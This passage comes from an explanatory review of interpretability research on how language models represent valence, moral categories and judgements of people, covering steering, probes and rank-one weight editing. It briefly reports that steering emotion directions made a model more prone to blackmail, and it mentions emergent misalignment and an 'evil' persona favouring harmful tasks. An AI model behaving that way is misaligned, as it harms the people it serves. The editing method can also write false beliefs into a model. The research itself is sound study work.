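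Some attention heads also wrote valence to the person's name when it reappeared near the end of the story. That valence came from the prompt, since nothing in Pythia's weights connects an arbitrary John with a dislike of parties. A negative score at a comma or a name therefore doesn't by itself show that the model stores a negative judgement of it. For example, a negative score at Dunstan Pryke's name could come from earlier text that mentions drownings.

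### Emotions and the depth of valence

In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended this approach from sentiment to emotions, in the much larger model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found directions for 171 emotion concepts. Steering along these directions changed Claude's preferences and made some kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail, more common. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results and repeats part of the study with two small open models.

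To find similar directions, van der Ben and colleagues had a model write nine short stories for each of the 171 emotions, in which characters feel the emotion but the text never names it. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, then subtracted the components that accounted for much of the variation among 40 neutral stories, to reduce the influence of ordinary subject matter and style. This left one vector per emotion in each layer.

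The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular line along which they vary most after that, and so on. If valence is the main way in which a model distinguishes emotions, positions along the first line should match human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The correlation was 0.81 in Claude, and in the open models it peaked at 0.83 (Gemma-4-E4B) and 0.76 (Apertus-8B). The second line matched ratings of arousal, meaning how calm or agitated an emotion is, but less closely. In the open models, this correlation was at most 0.45 with stories by Gemma and at most 0.21 with stories by Apertus, so the result depends partly on the texts.

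The peak correlations are the best values among dozens of layers, and the two models reached them at different depths. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero for the first half of the network and then rose steeply. In Gemma, it peaked within the first 16 of 42 layers and then fell sharply. Gemma's emotion vectors stayed in much the same arrangement during the fall, so they probably still contained the information about valence, but no longer along the line of greatest variation. The direction that best matched valence also changed from layer to layer. In Apertus, on its own stories, the directions from any two layers had a cosine similarity of at most 0.49, so a probe that measures valence correctly in layer 20 could give meaningless scores in layer 30.

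The replication is also only correlational, since van der Ben and colleagues did not steer either model. The valence of an emotion is also different from a judgement of the person who feels it. In a story where Pryke celebrates escaping prosecution, a bad man feels a positive emotion. A model that used one direction for both would have difficulty representing this story, so emotion vectors are at best indirect evidence about judgements.

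*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports another difference in depth, between good and bad news. The study tested three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 100 sets of prompts, each with a good, bad and neutral version. In one set, the user has just been accepted into a PhD programme, been rejected, or received an email about it. Venkatesh ran each model on the neutral version, replaced its activations with those from the good or bad version one layer at a time, and measured how the next-word probabilities changed. The score was the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" and "wonderful", minus the average for words such as "noted" and "sorry".

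Patches from the good-news prompts had their greatest effect 53 to 66 per cent of the way through the network, and patches from the bad-news prompts at 14 to 27 per cent. Venkatesh concludes that the two are separate processes and not ends of one valence axis, but also offers a simpler explanation. The early layers may react to distinctive words such as "rejected" and "denied" on their own, whereas good news may depend more on context. The weaker results for prompts about careers, where one piece of bad news was that a contract "was not renewed", would fit this explanation.

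The measure is also ambiguous. The paper defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in the score, but bad news should lower the score. If the calculation took the highest signed value, the peak for bad news would be a layer where patching did not lower the score.

The steering results don't clearly support two separate processes either. Venkatesh computed a good-news direction as a difference of means. Adding it to the activations for neutral prompts shifted the output towards positive words in at least 92 per cent of cases. Subtracting it shifted the output towards negative words in 70 to 84 per cent, as one would expect if good and bad were opposite ends of one line. The direction from the bad-news prompts gave inconsistent results, and in the Llama model it had the opposite of the expected effect.

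Part of the disagreement about whether models represent good and bad on one axis or two is only about description. Tigges and colleagues point out that if a model has a direction x for how emotionally loaded a word is and a direction y for whether it is positive or negative, then x + y is a direction for positive words and x − y is a direction for negative words. A researcher could start with either pair and derive the other, since both describe the same plane.

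### One kind of good, or several?

"Good" can mean pleasant, morally right, true, well made or valuable. Tigges and colleagues were unsure whether the sentiment direction they had found was universal or only the main component of several related directions, and they suspected it would split further.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for separate directions for different kinds of moral concern. They used five categories from a psychological theory that divides people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, they wrote or collected about 200 scenarios and took the difference between the mean activations for that category and those for the other categories, or for breaches of mere convention. They did this in seven base models, which are trained only to predict text, and seven models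 trained further to follow instructions.

They then applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled by category. In every base model and for every category, posts with the matching label tended to score higher, so the directions must come from ordinary text prediction and not only from later training. Some of the differences were small. At the best layer, the scores of moral posts differed from the baseline by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, and at 0.16 the two groups overlap almost completely. Steering gave clearer results. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, adding the direction changed the answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the amount added.

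Yu and colleagues take this as support for the view that morality has several dimensions and does not reduce to harm. But their method would hide a dimension that the categories share. Suppose that the activation for any wrong act contains a common "bad" component g, plus a component for the kind of wrong it is. The care direction is then approximately

(g + care) − (g + average of the others) = care − average of the others

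and g disappears. The directions therefore show that models distinguish cruelty from cheating. They don't show whether a model also represents both as bad in the same way, and it is this common component that a judgement such as "Pryke is a bad man" would most likely use.

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) reach the opposite conclusion by a different method. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and applied principal component analysis. In layer 28 of 48, the first component accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variation and correlated at 0.892 with the model's answer. No other component's correlation reached 0.3. They call the first component the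 judgement axis. Shifting the activations along this axis also changed how the model rated the sentiment of news headlines, which had not been used to find the axis.

Lu and colleagues then compared this judgement axis with two others. They found a valence axis by asking the model whether single words such as "gain" and "loss" were positive or negative, and a truth axis by asking whether statements about alphabetical order, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", were right or wrong. The judgement axis had a correlation of 0.964 with the valence axis and 0.995 with the truth axis. They concluded that the model represents "good" and "true" on a shared dimension, the valence-assent axis.

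These figures sound as though the three axes were almost identical, but they are correlations between projections. For the truth comparison, the researchers projected the activation for each alphabet question onto the truth axis and onto the judgement axis, and correlated the two sets of numbers. Suppose that these activations fall into two groups, one where the model is about to answer "right" and one where it is about to answer "wrong", and that the groups lie on either side of their average along a line u. Apart from a little noise, each activation measured from that average is then

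h = c·u, with c = +1 or −1

Apart from noise, the projections of cu onto two axes a and b are c(a·u) and c(b·u). Each takes only two values, and both change when c changes. If neither axis is perpendicular to u and the noise is small, the correlation between the projections will therefore be close to 1, or to −1 if the axes point in opposite directions along u, however large the angle between a and b.

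Comparing the axes directly gives lower values. The correlation between the judgement axis and the truth axis was 0.640, an angle of about 50 degrees. For valence it was 0.556, or about 56 degrees, and it ranged from 0.327 to 0.684 across the eight models in the study. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so the axes overlap considerably, but they are far from identical.

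The overlap might also come from the answers rather than from what the model is judging. In all three tasks, the researchers measured activations just before the model gave either a favourable answer (support, positive, right) or an unfavourable one (oppose, negative, wrong). An axis for "about to give the favourable answer" would appear in each task even if the model represented goodness and truth separately.

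Some of the results support this reading. Gemma-2-9B got only 51 per cent of the alphabet questions right. Positions along its truth axis predicted the model's own answers with a score of 1.000 and the truth with a score of 0.706, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, although in the largest, Qwen2.5-72B, the axis predicted the truth slightly better than the answers. Lu and colleagues accept that the axis reflects what the model endorses rather than what is correct, which is why they chose the word "assent".

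The axis can't just be a signal for one particular answer, because the answers took different forms. The model answered "A" or "B" for the abortion statements and "M" or "N" for the headlines. In another test, it chose between two words without being asked a real question. Steering strongly affected choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but had no effect on choices between words like "apple" and "banana". These results don't show whether the axis represents an evaluation or only makes favourable answers more likely.

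A better test of whether an axis represents truth or assent would also ask the model whether each statement is mistaken. The correct answer for a true statement would then be "no", so the statement's score should reverse on an axis of assent but stay the same on a truth axis.

This can mislead anyone who tries to read a model's judgement of a person from its activations. If a user asks "Is Dunstan Pryke a crook?" and the model is about to answer "yes", the activation at the last token may lie at the favourable end of the axis, even though the answer is unfavourable to him.

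In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested more directly whether models confuse different kinds of good. They wrote 17 sentences about very moral, very immoral or more neutral acts, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" became, in the worst version, "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." The correlation between ratings of morality and grammar was only 0.05 for human participants, but 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model rated a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop −3.77 and a sentence about paying for clean water projects 9.29.

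In a second set of sentences, the same acts took place near an unrelated object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch, and the model had to rate economic value. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings correlated more strongly with the morality of the act (0.73) than with the price of the object (0.30). By contrast, the moral ratings of this model and others matched people's very closely and hardly depended on grammar or price. The large closed models in the study did not show the confusion, though some smaller closed ones, such as GPT-5.4 nano, did.

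Cho and colleagues also used difference of means to find a direction for each of the three kinds of value, contrasting good deeds with bad ones, correct sentences with incorrect ones, and expensive objects with cheap ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the sentences' projections onto the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of up to 0.75. For the moral and economic directions, the correlation was positive in an early layer (0.37) but strongly negative in a middle one (−0.80), which would be odd if both were versions of a single axis.

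The researchers then changed the activations along the moral direction while the model rated grammar or economic value. Where ordinary ablation would subtract the component of h along v once, they subtracted it twice, which reverses it:

h ← h − 2(h·v)v

They reversed the moral representation because ordinary ablation hadn't reliably changed even the moral ratings. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reversal raised the correlation between economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer and brought the grammar ratings closer to people's, although both effects varied across layers. If the model had only one representation of good, the reversal should have ruined these ratings as well. The model therefore had separate information about price and grammar, and moral information had been interfering with it.

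These studies suggest that models have several overlapping directions for different kinds of good. The number of directions a study finds depends partly on what it contrasts. Comparing one moral category with another removes whatever they share, while requiring a favourable or unfavourable answer on every task makes it more prominent. Because the directions overlap, a model trained to judge Pryke immoral might also underrate the value of his ferries. The one-way influence that Cho and colleagues found suggests that training the model to judge his ferries worthless would have less effect on how it represents his character.

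### A direction is not a place in the weights

These findings concern directions, which are a way for activations to carry information. Finding a direction for judgements doesn't show which weights put the information there, or whether those weights respond to one person or to many. The findings on recall concern whether particular MLP layers store facts, so comparing the two doesn't show that models store judgements differently from facts.

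The arithmetic of the residual stream makes this clearer. Because the vector at a name is a running total, its projection onto the valence direction is also a sum:

v·h = v·e + v·c₁ + v·c₂ + …

where e is the name's initial vector and each c is the contribution of one component. Suppose that the total at Pryke's name is −3. A single neuron that responds only to Pryke might have added all of it, as the keyed-association account would have it. On the general-disposition account, training might have changed the weights so that the model adds −3 at any person's name. Or the early layers might have recalled that Pryke falsified safety records, after which a neuron that responds to fraud by anyone added −3, which would be a constructed judgement. A probe would give the same reading in each case.

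Facts have shared formats too. The linear map that Hernandez and colleagues derived for instruments is the same for Miles Davis as for any other musician, but the fact that he played the trumpet is specific to him. The price direction in *Value Entanglement* is a closer parallel to valence because it also runs from low to high. In Qwen2.5-7B, projections onto this direction had a correlation of 0.77 with retail prices for objects that the researchers had not used to find it. The model could still have stored information about particular watches, rather than only a general tendency to rate things as expensive. Similarly, a valence direction that applies to everyone is compatible with separately stored judgements of individuals.

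Finding the components that process valence doesn't show whether models store judgements the way they store facts, either. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, traced how models such as GPT-2 complete the text "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is" with a word like "bad". They found attention heads that favour repeating "good", and a competing circuit of attention heads and MLP layers that combines "good" with the label "Negative" to produce the opposite word. But the prompt doesn't name the film, and the circuit handles whatever sentiment the prompt supplies. A model could use the same components for a stored verdict on a particular film or for one it had just read.

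For the same reason, removing a valence direction from a model's activations is a poor test of where a judgement comes from. If the model then stopped disparaging Pryke, the judgement might have been a keyed association, a general disposition or a conclusion from his record, since all three could affect the output through that direction.

A shared format might still affect how far a judgement spreads during training. If many kinds of bad lie close together in the activations, a weight change meant for one could easily alter the others. Cho and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated ways. They think the different kinds of harm were already close together before that training. They found the overlap in base models as well as in models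 with further training, which fits the idea, but they had not yet tested the link to emergent misalignment.

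## Is a name's valence stored, or worked out each time?

Psychologists have a similar disagreement about people. Russell Fazio treats an attitude as an association in memory between an object and an evaluation of it. If the association is strong, seeing the object brings the evaluation to mind even when the person isn't trying to judge anything. Norbert Schwarz argues that people instead form an evaluation when they need one, from whatever information comes to mind most easily. This would explain why people report different attitudes when an interviewer rewords a question or changes the questions before it.

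These views roughly match keyed association and constructed judgement. The comparison with human memory suggests what to measure, though it is no guide to how transformers work. If a model stores a verdict on Dunstan Pryke, the invented ferry owner, it should retrieve that verdict whenever it processes his name, even if nobody asks for one. If it constructs the verdict, the result should depend on which facts it can recall and on what else is in the prompt.

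### Valence in the first layer

The first layer seems a natural place to look for stored valence, because the model has done so little processing by then. Tigges and colleagues coloured each token in samples of web text, including proper nouns, by its position on the sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small. If a name is strongly negative there, the model has had little chance to recall what the person did and draw a conclusion from it.

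To check the scores, the researchers had GPT-4 label a sample of tokens as positive, neutral or negative. Among the 0.1 per cent of tokens at either end of the scale, the scores matched the labels 78 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the method used to find the direction. Most tokens in the wide middle of the range were neutral. But the check covered all kinds of words and did not assess names separately.

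A coloured name illustrates stored valence but doesn't test for it, because even one layer of attention can bring in sentiment from earlier words, and names are among the places where these models collect the sentiment of the surrounding text. A single distinctive surname might have a negative initial vector, but at the first layer "Dunstan" could still refer to anyone with that name.

### How models rate public figures

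Models' descriptions of famous people might also reveal stored verdicts. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested this with 19 models and 3,991 politicians, activists and other politically relevant people. They first gave each model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They repeated this in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported.

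The ratings varied by developer. When prompted in English, Google's Gemini rated people associated with progressive causes more favourably than xAI's Grok did, while Grok gave higher ratings to people associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably than the American models did.

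All three accounts can explain these patterns. The models might have learned a separate verdict on each politician, they might have a general tendency to favour certain causes, or they might recall what someone campaigned for and evaluate that. Buyl and colleagues mostly averaged the ratings of people who shared one of 61 ideological tags, so their results are better evidence of attitudes to causes than of attitudes to individuals.

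The effect of language is more informative. The same model rated people differently depending on the language of the prompt. A single stored judgement of a person should be the same in every language, provided the model links each version of the name to the same person. The variation therefore suggests that something besides a single stored judgement affects the ratings. But language might change either how a model describes Snowden or how it rates the description.

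Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, kept the text fixed and changed only the name. They took 450 sentences from political journalism, such as one about somebody who "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", and inserted each of 1,319 politicians' names into every sentence. Seven models had to decide whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person named. The right answer doesn't depend on the name, so the researchers measured how much the models' answers varied:

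IC = (1/m) Σᵢ H(Yᵢ)

Here m is the number of sentences, Yᵢ is the collection of labels a model gives sentence i across all the names, and H is the entropy of those labels. Entropy is zero if all the labels are the same and greatest if the three labels are equally common.

The inconsistency score, IC, was above zero for every model in every language tested. Random sampling can't explain this, because the researchers always took the model's most probable answer. On average, the models labelled the same sentences more favourably when the politician named was left-wing or centrist than when the politician was on the right or far right. Replacing the politicians with invented people of the same gender, age and country made the labels more consistent, though some variation remained. Knowledge of the real politicians therefore seems to account for part of the effect.

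That knowledge need not include a judgement of the person. Politicians with similar alignments received similar labels, as we would expect if a model retrieves the fact that someone belongs to the far right and uses it to interpret the sentence. Such facts are readily available to models. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a model placed the leaders of Spain's three main parties at 3, 8 and 9 on a left–right scale, and its answers varied by at most one point.

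Consistent ratings also don't show that a judgement is stored. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), 34 models rated 12 persona profiles three times each. The average reliability across runs was 0.965, where 1 means perfect agreement, and the models ranked the profiles in nearly the same order. The profiles were in the prompt, so a model could have reached the same judgement each time from the same information, without having stored it.

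A missing rating also doesn't mean that there is no verdict. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) asked models to compare the presidential candidates on various traits. The refusal rate was above 40 per cent for every trait and varied considerably between models. Developers may have trained some models to avoid such comparisons, which would hide a verdict without removing it.

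An experiment with newer models comes closer to isolating individuals. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models short notes about job applicants and asked them to rate each applicant's suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, based only on the note. Some notes mentioned only hobbies. Each applicant had either a neutral invented name, the exact name of one of 995 widely viewed public figures, or a name that partly matched a public figure's.

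With these sparse notes, a famous name raised the average rating by 0.28 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1.08, and by 0.22 points in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 4.70. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave almost everyone a 5. Only Gemini's increase remained statistically reliable among the 70 per cent of figures that the researchers set aside for confirmation. Sharing only a first name or a surname with a famous person made no reliable difference, so the effect seems to depend on recognising a particular person.

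The models also had to label each applicant's occupation. GPT-5.6 Luna changed 4.4 per cent of these labels to the famous person's occupation, which suggests that it sometimes treated the applicant as the celebrity and used facts about the celebrity's career. Gemini never changed a label this way but still gave higher ratings, as one would expect if the name brought up an evaluation directly, without the facts. But the instructions allowed "cannot determine" as an answer, so Gemini might have recalled the facts and used them in the rating without reporting them in the label.

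Another result suggests that a name can affect ratings indirectly. Mentioning that the applicant had once met the public figure at an airport raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rating by 0.19 points when the note was sparse, but lowered it by 0.25 points when the note contained more information, so the name did not simply pass on a positive value. Wang and Song also pooled all the figures, admired or not, so their averages measure the effect of fame more than the effect of valence.

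### An evaluation that follows the context

The strongest evidence that models work out valence each time comes from research on what they choose to do. Gilg and colleagues looked for evaluative representations, which they define as representations of how favourable an object is to a model in its current context. They required such a representation to predict what the model prefers, change when those preferences change, and influence the model's choices.

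They collected 6,000 tasks, including maths problems, coding requests, creative writing and harmful requests. They showed a model two tasks at a time and had it choose one to complete. From many such choices they estimated a utility μ for each task, a number that summarises how strongly the model tends to prefer it. In simplified form, the statistical model is

P(i chosen over j) = F(μᵢ − μⱼ)

where F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If two tasks have equal utilities, the model should choose each about half the time, and a larger difference should make its choice more predictable. The researchers used the utilities that made the observed choices most likely.

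They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activations at the marker that ends the user's message:

μ̂ = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, and the learned weights w are what they call the preference vector. They fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks and tested it on 1,000 others, using utilities from a separate round of choices. The correlation between predicted and measured utilities was 0.867 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When they fitted the probe on all but one topic and tested it on the topic left out, repeating this for each topic, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872.

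A probe might predict utilities by recognising what a task is about, since a model that tends to avoid harmful requests will generally give them low utilities. To estimate how well a probe could do from a task's content alone, the researchers trained a second probe on vectors from a text encoder, a separate model that represents the content of a text. This second probe predicted the utilities less accurately than the first. A better way to tell whether a probe detects evaluation or only description is to keep the task the same and change the model's preferences.

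In one method, the researchers added an instruction such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese." For tasks about cheese and the other subjects they tried, the change in the probe's score had a correlation of about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. They also set preferences against each other, for example by telling the model that it loved cheese but found maths tedious, then offering it a maths problem about cheese. The correlation was still 0.88.

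A subtler version used a ten-sentence biography and changed only one sentence, which might describe the character as fascinated by TED talks on AI or painfully bored by them. The researchers compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two biographies and checked which task's score changed most. It was the task matching the altered interest in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Nothing else differed, so the scores depended on a preference that the model could only have taken from the prompt.

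The largest change involved an "evil" persona. The researchers paired about 500 harmful requests with harmless requests on the same topics, and supplied each with a response that carried it out. They measured the score at the end of each response and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average. With Gemma's default assistant persona, the difference was −4.52, so harmful tasks scored much lower. Under the evil persona it was +1.15, so they scored higher. With the probe trained on the text encoder, the difference was −3.23 for the assistant and −1.01 for the evil persona, so harmful tasks scored lower under both.

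This suggests that the preference vector tracks something the encoder misses, but the comparison has limits. The difference reversed completely only in Gemma, at the end of the supplied response. It shrank without changing sign at the end of the user's message in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen. The encoder is also not purely descriptive, since an instruction to lie reversed its scores for true and false statements. A description of a conversation can therefore sometimes include enough information to produce such a reversal.

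To test the remaining requirement, which concerned choice, the researchers added the preference vector to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it from those at the other's while Gemma chose between the two tasks. With additions of up to 6 per cent of the average size of an activation, the probability that Gemma chose the favoured task ranged from about 0.01 to 0.99, depending on the sign. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The method also worked on pairs with one harmful and one harmless task. It did not produce a similar effect in Qwen, so the evidence that this direction controls choices comes from one model.

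Gilg and colleagues also tested the probe on personas it had not been trained on. The default assistant's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the evil persona's (−0.146), but the probe trained on the assistant still predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of +0.243. This modest correlation fits the idea that several personas use some of the same representation of "good" while disagreeing about what counts as good.

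All of this evidence concerns tasks, which limits what it implies about people. The prompt described each task in full, so the model could work out an evaluation from the description, and there was no name that training might have linked to a judgement. With a person, the prompt may contain only a name, and the model has to draw anything else it uses from its weights. A score taken at the end of the message can't show how much of the evaluation came from the name alone, because by then the model has read the whole prompt.

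Even the cheese results are consistent with some storage. The 0.95 correlation is between changes in scores and changes in choices, so it doesn't show where the model's original attitude to cheese came from. Similarly, a model might retrieve a stored judgement of Pryke and reverse it when playing an admirer of fraud.

Wanting to do a task is also different from approving of the people in it. A model that judged Pryke a crook might gladly write an exposé of him but be reluctant to write his eulogy. Its judgement would raise the utility of the first task and lower that of the second, so the average of the two might not reflect the judgement at all.

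### Valence without any stated reason

A model can evaluate something without being given reasons in the text. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, attached valence to meaningless labels such as "Zone K7" by changing a model's activations. They had the model write six short passages about being in each of two zones. Then they ran the same text through the model again, adding a positive or negative valence vector only during the passages about one zone. After they stopped adding the vector, they asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

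The text contained no clue to which zone they had steered. However, the model keeps keys and values computed from earlier tokens for attention to use later, and the steering changed these. The researchers measured the model's preference as

m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

and subtracted the value that the same text produced without steering. In five of seven models, this difference rose with the amount of positive valence they had added, and a question about which zone to avoid reversed the effect. The effect also appeared when the conversation contained just the labels and empty replies.

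After steering, most of the models could still repeat the first passage about a zone accurately, so steering changed their evaluation of the zone without removing their memory of the text. Berg and Kaiser compare this with findings by Bechara and colleagues that damage to different parts of the human brain can separately impair memory for facts and the emotions attached to them.

The valence seemed to belong to the zone more than to any particular visitor. When the passages described visits by a woman called Maya, steering them changed the model's own choice about as much as it did when the model was the visitor. The steering also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone.

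If a model can associate a bare label with good or bad within one conversation, training might create a similar association between a name and a judgement. But the experimenters inserted these associations, which lasted only for the conversation. They are evidence that the later stages of a model can use such an association, but not that ordinary training would store one in the weights.

How much valence affects a model's choices also depends on training. In the base version of OLMo-2-32B, the hidden valence hardly affected choices. The effect emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, in which developers train a model on preferred and rejected answers. The valence direction barely changed between versions. So a probe might find the same negative score at Pryke's name in a base model and a chat model, but the score might affect only the chat model's choices.

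### A test with two invented people

An experiment could test whether a model stores a verdict on a person or infers it from what the person did. It would give two people the same record and train the model on a verdict about only one of them. Suppose a developer trains a model on flatly worded texts saying that two invented people, Dunstan Pryke and Leonard Haske, each owned a ferry company and falsified its safety records. The texts about the two men are identical except for the names. Further texts call Pryke a bad man without giving reasons, and an equal number make neutral remarks about Haske. The model also learns a few harmless facts about a dentist.

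After training, the experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "The next name on the list is Dunstan Pryke" and measures valence at the last token of the name. At that point the model has no information about what the user wants. The experimenter repeats it for Haske and the dentist, using a valence direction found from other people in the same layer, and subtracts each name's score before training. Imagine these results:

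| Person | Deeds learned | Verdict learned | Change in valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunstan Pryke | Falsified records | Bad man | −1.8 |
| Leonard Haske | Falsified records | None | −1.0 |
| The dentist | Nothing discreditable | None | −0.3 |

The dentist's change estimates how much harsher the model has become about people in general. Subtracting it from Haske's change gives the effect of the deeds:

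−1.0 − (−0.3) = −0.7

Subtracting Haske's change from Pryke's gives the additional effect of the trained verdict:

−1.8 − (−1.0) = −0.8

If the model relied only on keyed association, only the last of these effects would appear. If it relied only on a general disposition, all three scores would fall equally. If it relied only on constructed judgement, Pryke and Haske would score the same, because the model has the same facts about both. In this example, all three mechanisms contribute.

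The accounts differ less clearly on when the effect of the deeds should appear. A model might form a judgement only when a question requires it, in which case Haske's score at the name would barely change. Or it might recall his deeds and evaluate them while processing his name, before anyone asks. Measuring each layer could help. If a probe detects the falsified records in an early layer and negative valence only several layers later, the model may be deriving the valence from the records. The order alone wouldn't prove this, since two separate lookups could also finish in different layers.

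The experiment would need several controls. The names might have different associations even after subtracting the original scores, so it would be sensible to train another copy of the model with Pryke and Haske's roles exchanged, and to repeat the experiment with many pairs of names. The invented people should also be alike in other respects, such as gender. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, found that changing only the gender or grammatical person of a sentence's subject could alter whether models judged the sentence fair.

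The model might also learn more than a verdict from the insults. It might infer that Pryke had committed other crimes, and then his lower score would come from facts it doesn't attribute to Haske. To check for this, the experimenter should ask the model what each man did and look for invented offences. Or the model might learn only that people call Pryke bad. To test that, the experimenter could add a group of invented people with the same deeds and a poor reputation, using texts that report their neighbours' dislike but never condemn them directly.

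The valence direction also needs checking. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compared activations for acceptable and unacceptable versions of items in 14 models. Adding this direction raised the models' evaluations of moral, normative and descriptive items alike. A low score at Pryke's name might therefore indicate that something about him is unsatisfactory, rather than that he is morally bad. Comparing how the direction affects answers about his honesty and answers about, say, the quality of his boats would help distinguish the two.

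To find out whether the model uses the extra −0.8, the experimenter could replace the component of Pryke's vector along the valence direction with Haske's. If the model then wrote equally warm references for the two men, the difference in valence would have caused the difference in treatment. If Pryke's reference stayed colder, the training might also have linked his name to discouraging phrases in some other way.

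If Pryke and Haske had the same score, the result would be harder to interpret. The training might have left no verdict, or the model might encode one in a way that a linear probe can't detect. The model might also retrieve the verdict only at a later token, once a question makes it relevant. Measurements during questions about Pryke's character could reveal such a verdict, but by then it would be harder to tell whether the model had retrieved it or constructed it.

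The evil persona can sharpen that distinction if an instruction to admire successful fraud comes before the names, so that the model can use it while processing them. If Haske's negative score comes from an evaluation of his deeds, it should rise and perhaps become positive. A fixed verdict tied to Pryke's name should still lower his score by about 0.8 relative to Haske's. If the gap between the two men disappears or reverses, the model must be doing more than adding a fixed negative value whenever it represents Pryke.

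## Can a judgement be written into a few weights, as a fact can?

The experiment with Pryke and Haske would use ordinary training, in which the experimenter supplies texts but doesn't choose how each weight changes. Researchers can also write new content directly into a model by calculating a change to a single matrix. Meng and colleagues did this with facts in 2022. Others have since tried to edit stereotypes, models' own opinions and politicians' recorded positions.

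### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues wrote false facts into GPT-2 XL, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes only W, the second matrix of one MLP layer. It treats W as a memory that maps keys to values. A key here is the activity of all the layer's neurons at a name, not the weights of a single neuron. The value is what the layer adds to the vector at that name.

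The experimenter first chooses a layer, usually a middle layer identified by causal tracing. To find the key, they run the model on Curie's name 50 times, each time after a short, random opening, and average the neuron activity at the last token of the name. This average, k\*, depends mostly on Curie and only a little on the words before his name.

The next step is to find a value, v\*, that produces the new answer. An optimiser adjusts a vector until the model completes "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine" whenever that vector replaces the layer's output at his name. The optimiser also penalises changes to how the model completes "Pierre Curie is a", so that the edit disturbs the model's other information about him as little as possible.

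No weights have changed yet. The last step is to find a new matrix Ŵ that turns k\* into v\* exactly, while disturbing the layer's other pairs of keys and values as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises which patterns of neuron activity are common in Wikipedia text. The change to W has the same form as the rank-one adapter described earlier, with b = Λ and a = C⁻¹k\*.

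The equation also shows how far an edit spreads. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

At Curie's own key, s is 1 and the layer makes the full change, but at another physicist's name s should be close to 0. Multiplying by C⁻¹ helps by giving less weight to patterns that are common in text, such as those most names share. The method is therefore designed to produce a keyed association, whether or not ordinary training would.

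Meng and colleagues tested the method on false statements about real entities. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. They also checked whether this held for paraphrases, and whether the old answer remained more probable for "neighbours", other entities for which it is true.

| Model | New answer ahead | Also ahead in paraphrases | Old answer ahead for neighbours | Neighbours before the edit |
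|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (7,500 edits) | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 78.1% |
| GPT-J (2,000 edits) | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% | 83.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer of GPT-J also nearly always made the new answer more probable than the old one, but the score for neighbours fell to 10.3 per cent. A change to a single layer can therefore still affect other entities.

The rank-one edit also affected longer texts. The edited GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but still mistakenly called the physicist Robert Millikan an astronomer, as it had before the edit. However, the edits work in only one direction. Changing the location a model gives for the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark it names for Seattle. Similarly, a model edited to call Pryke a crook might not mention him when a user asks for an example of a crooked ferry owner.

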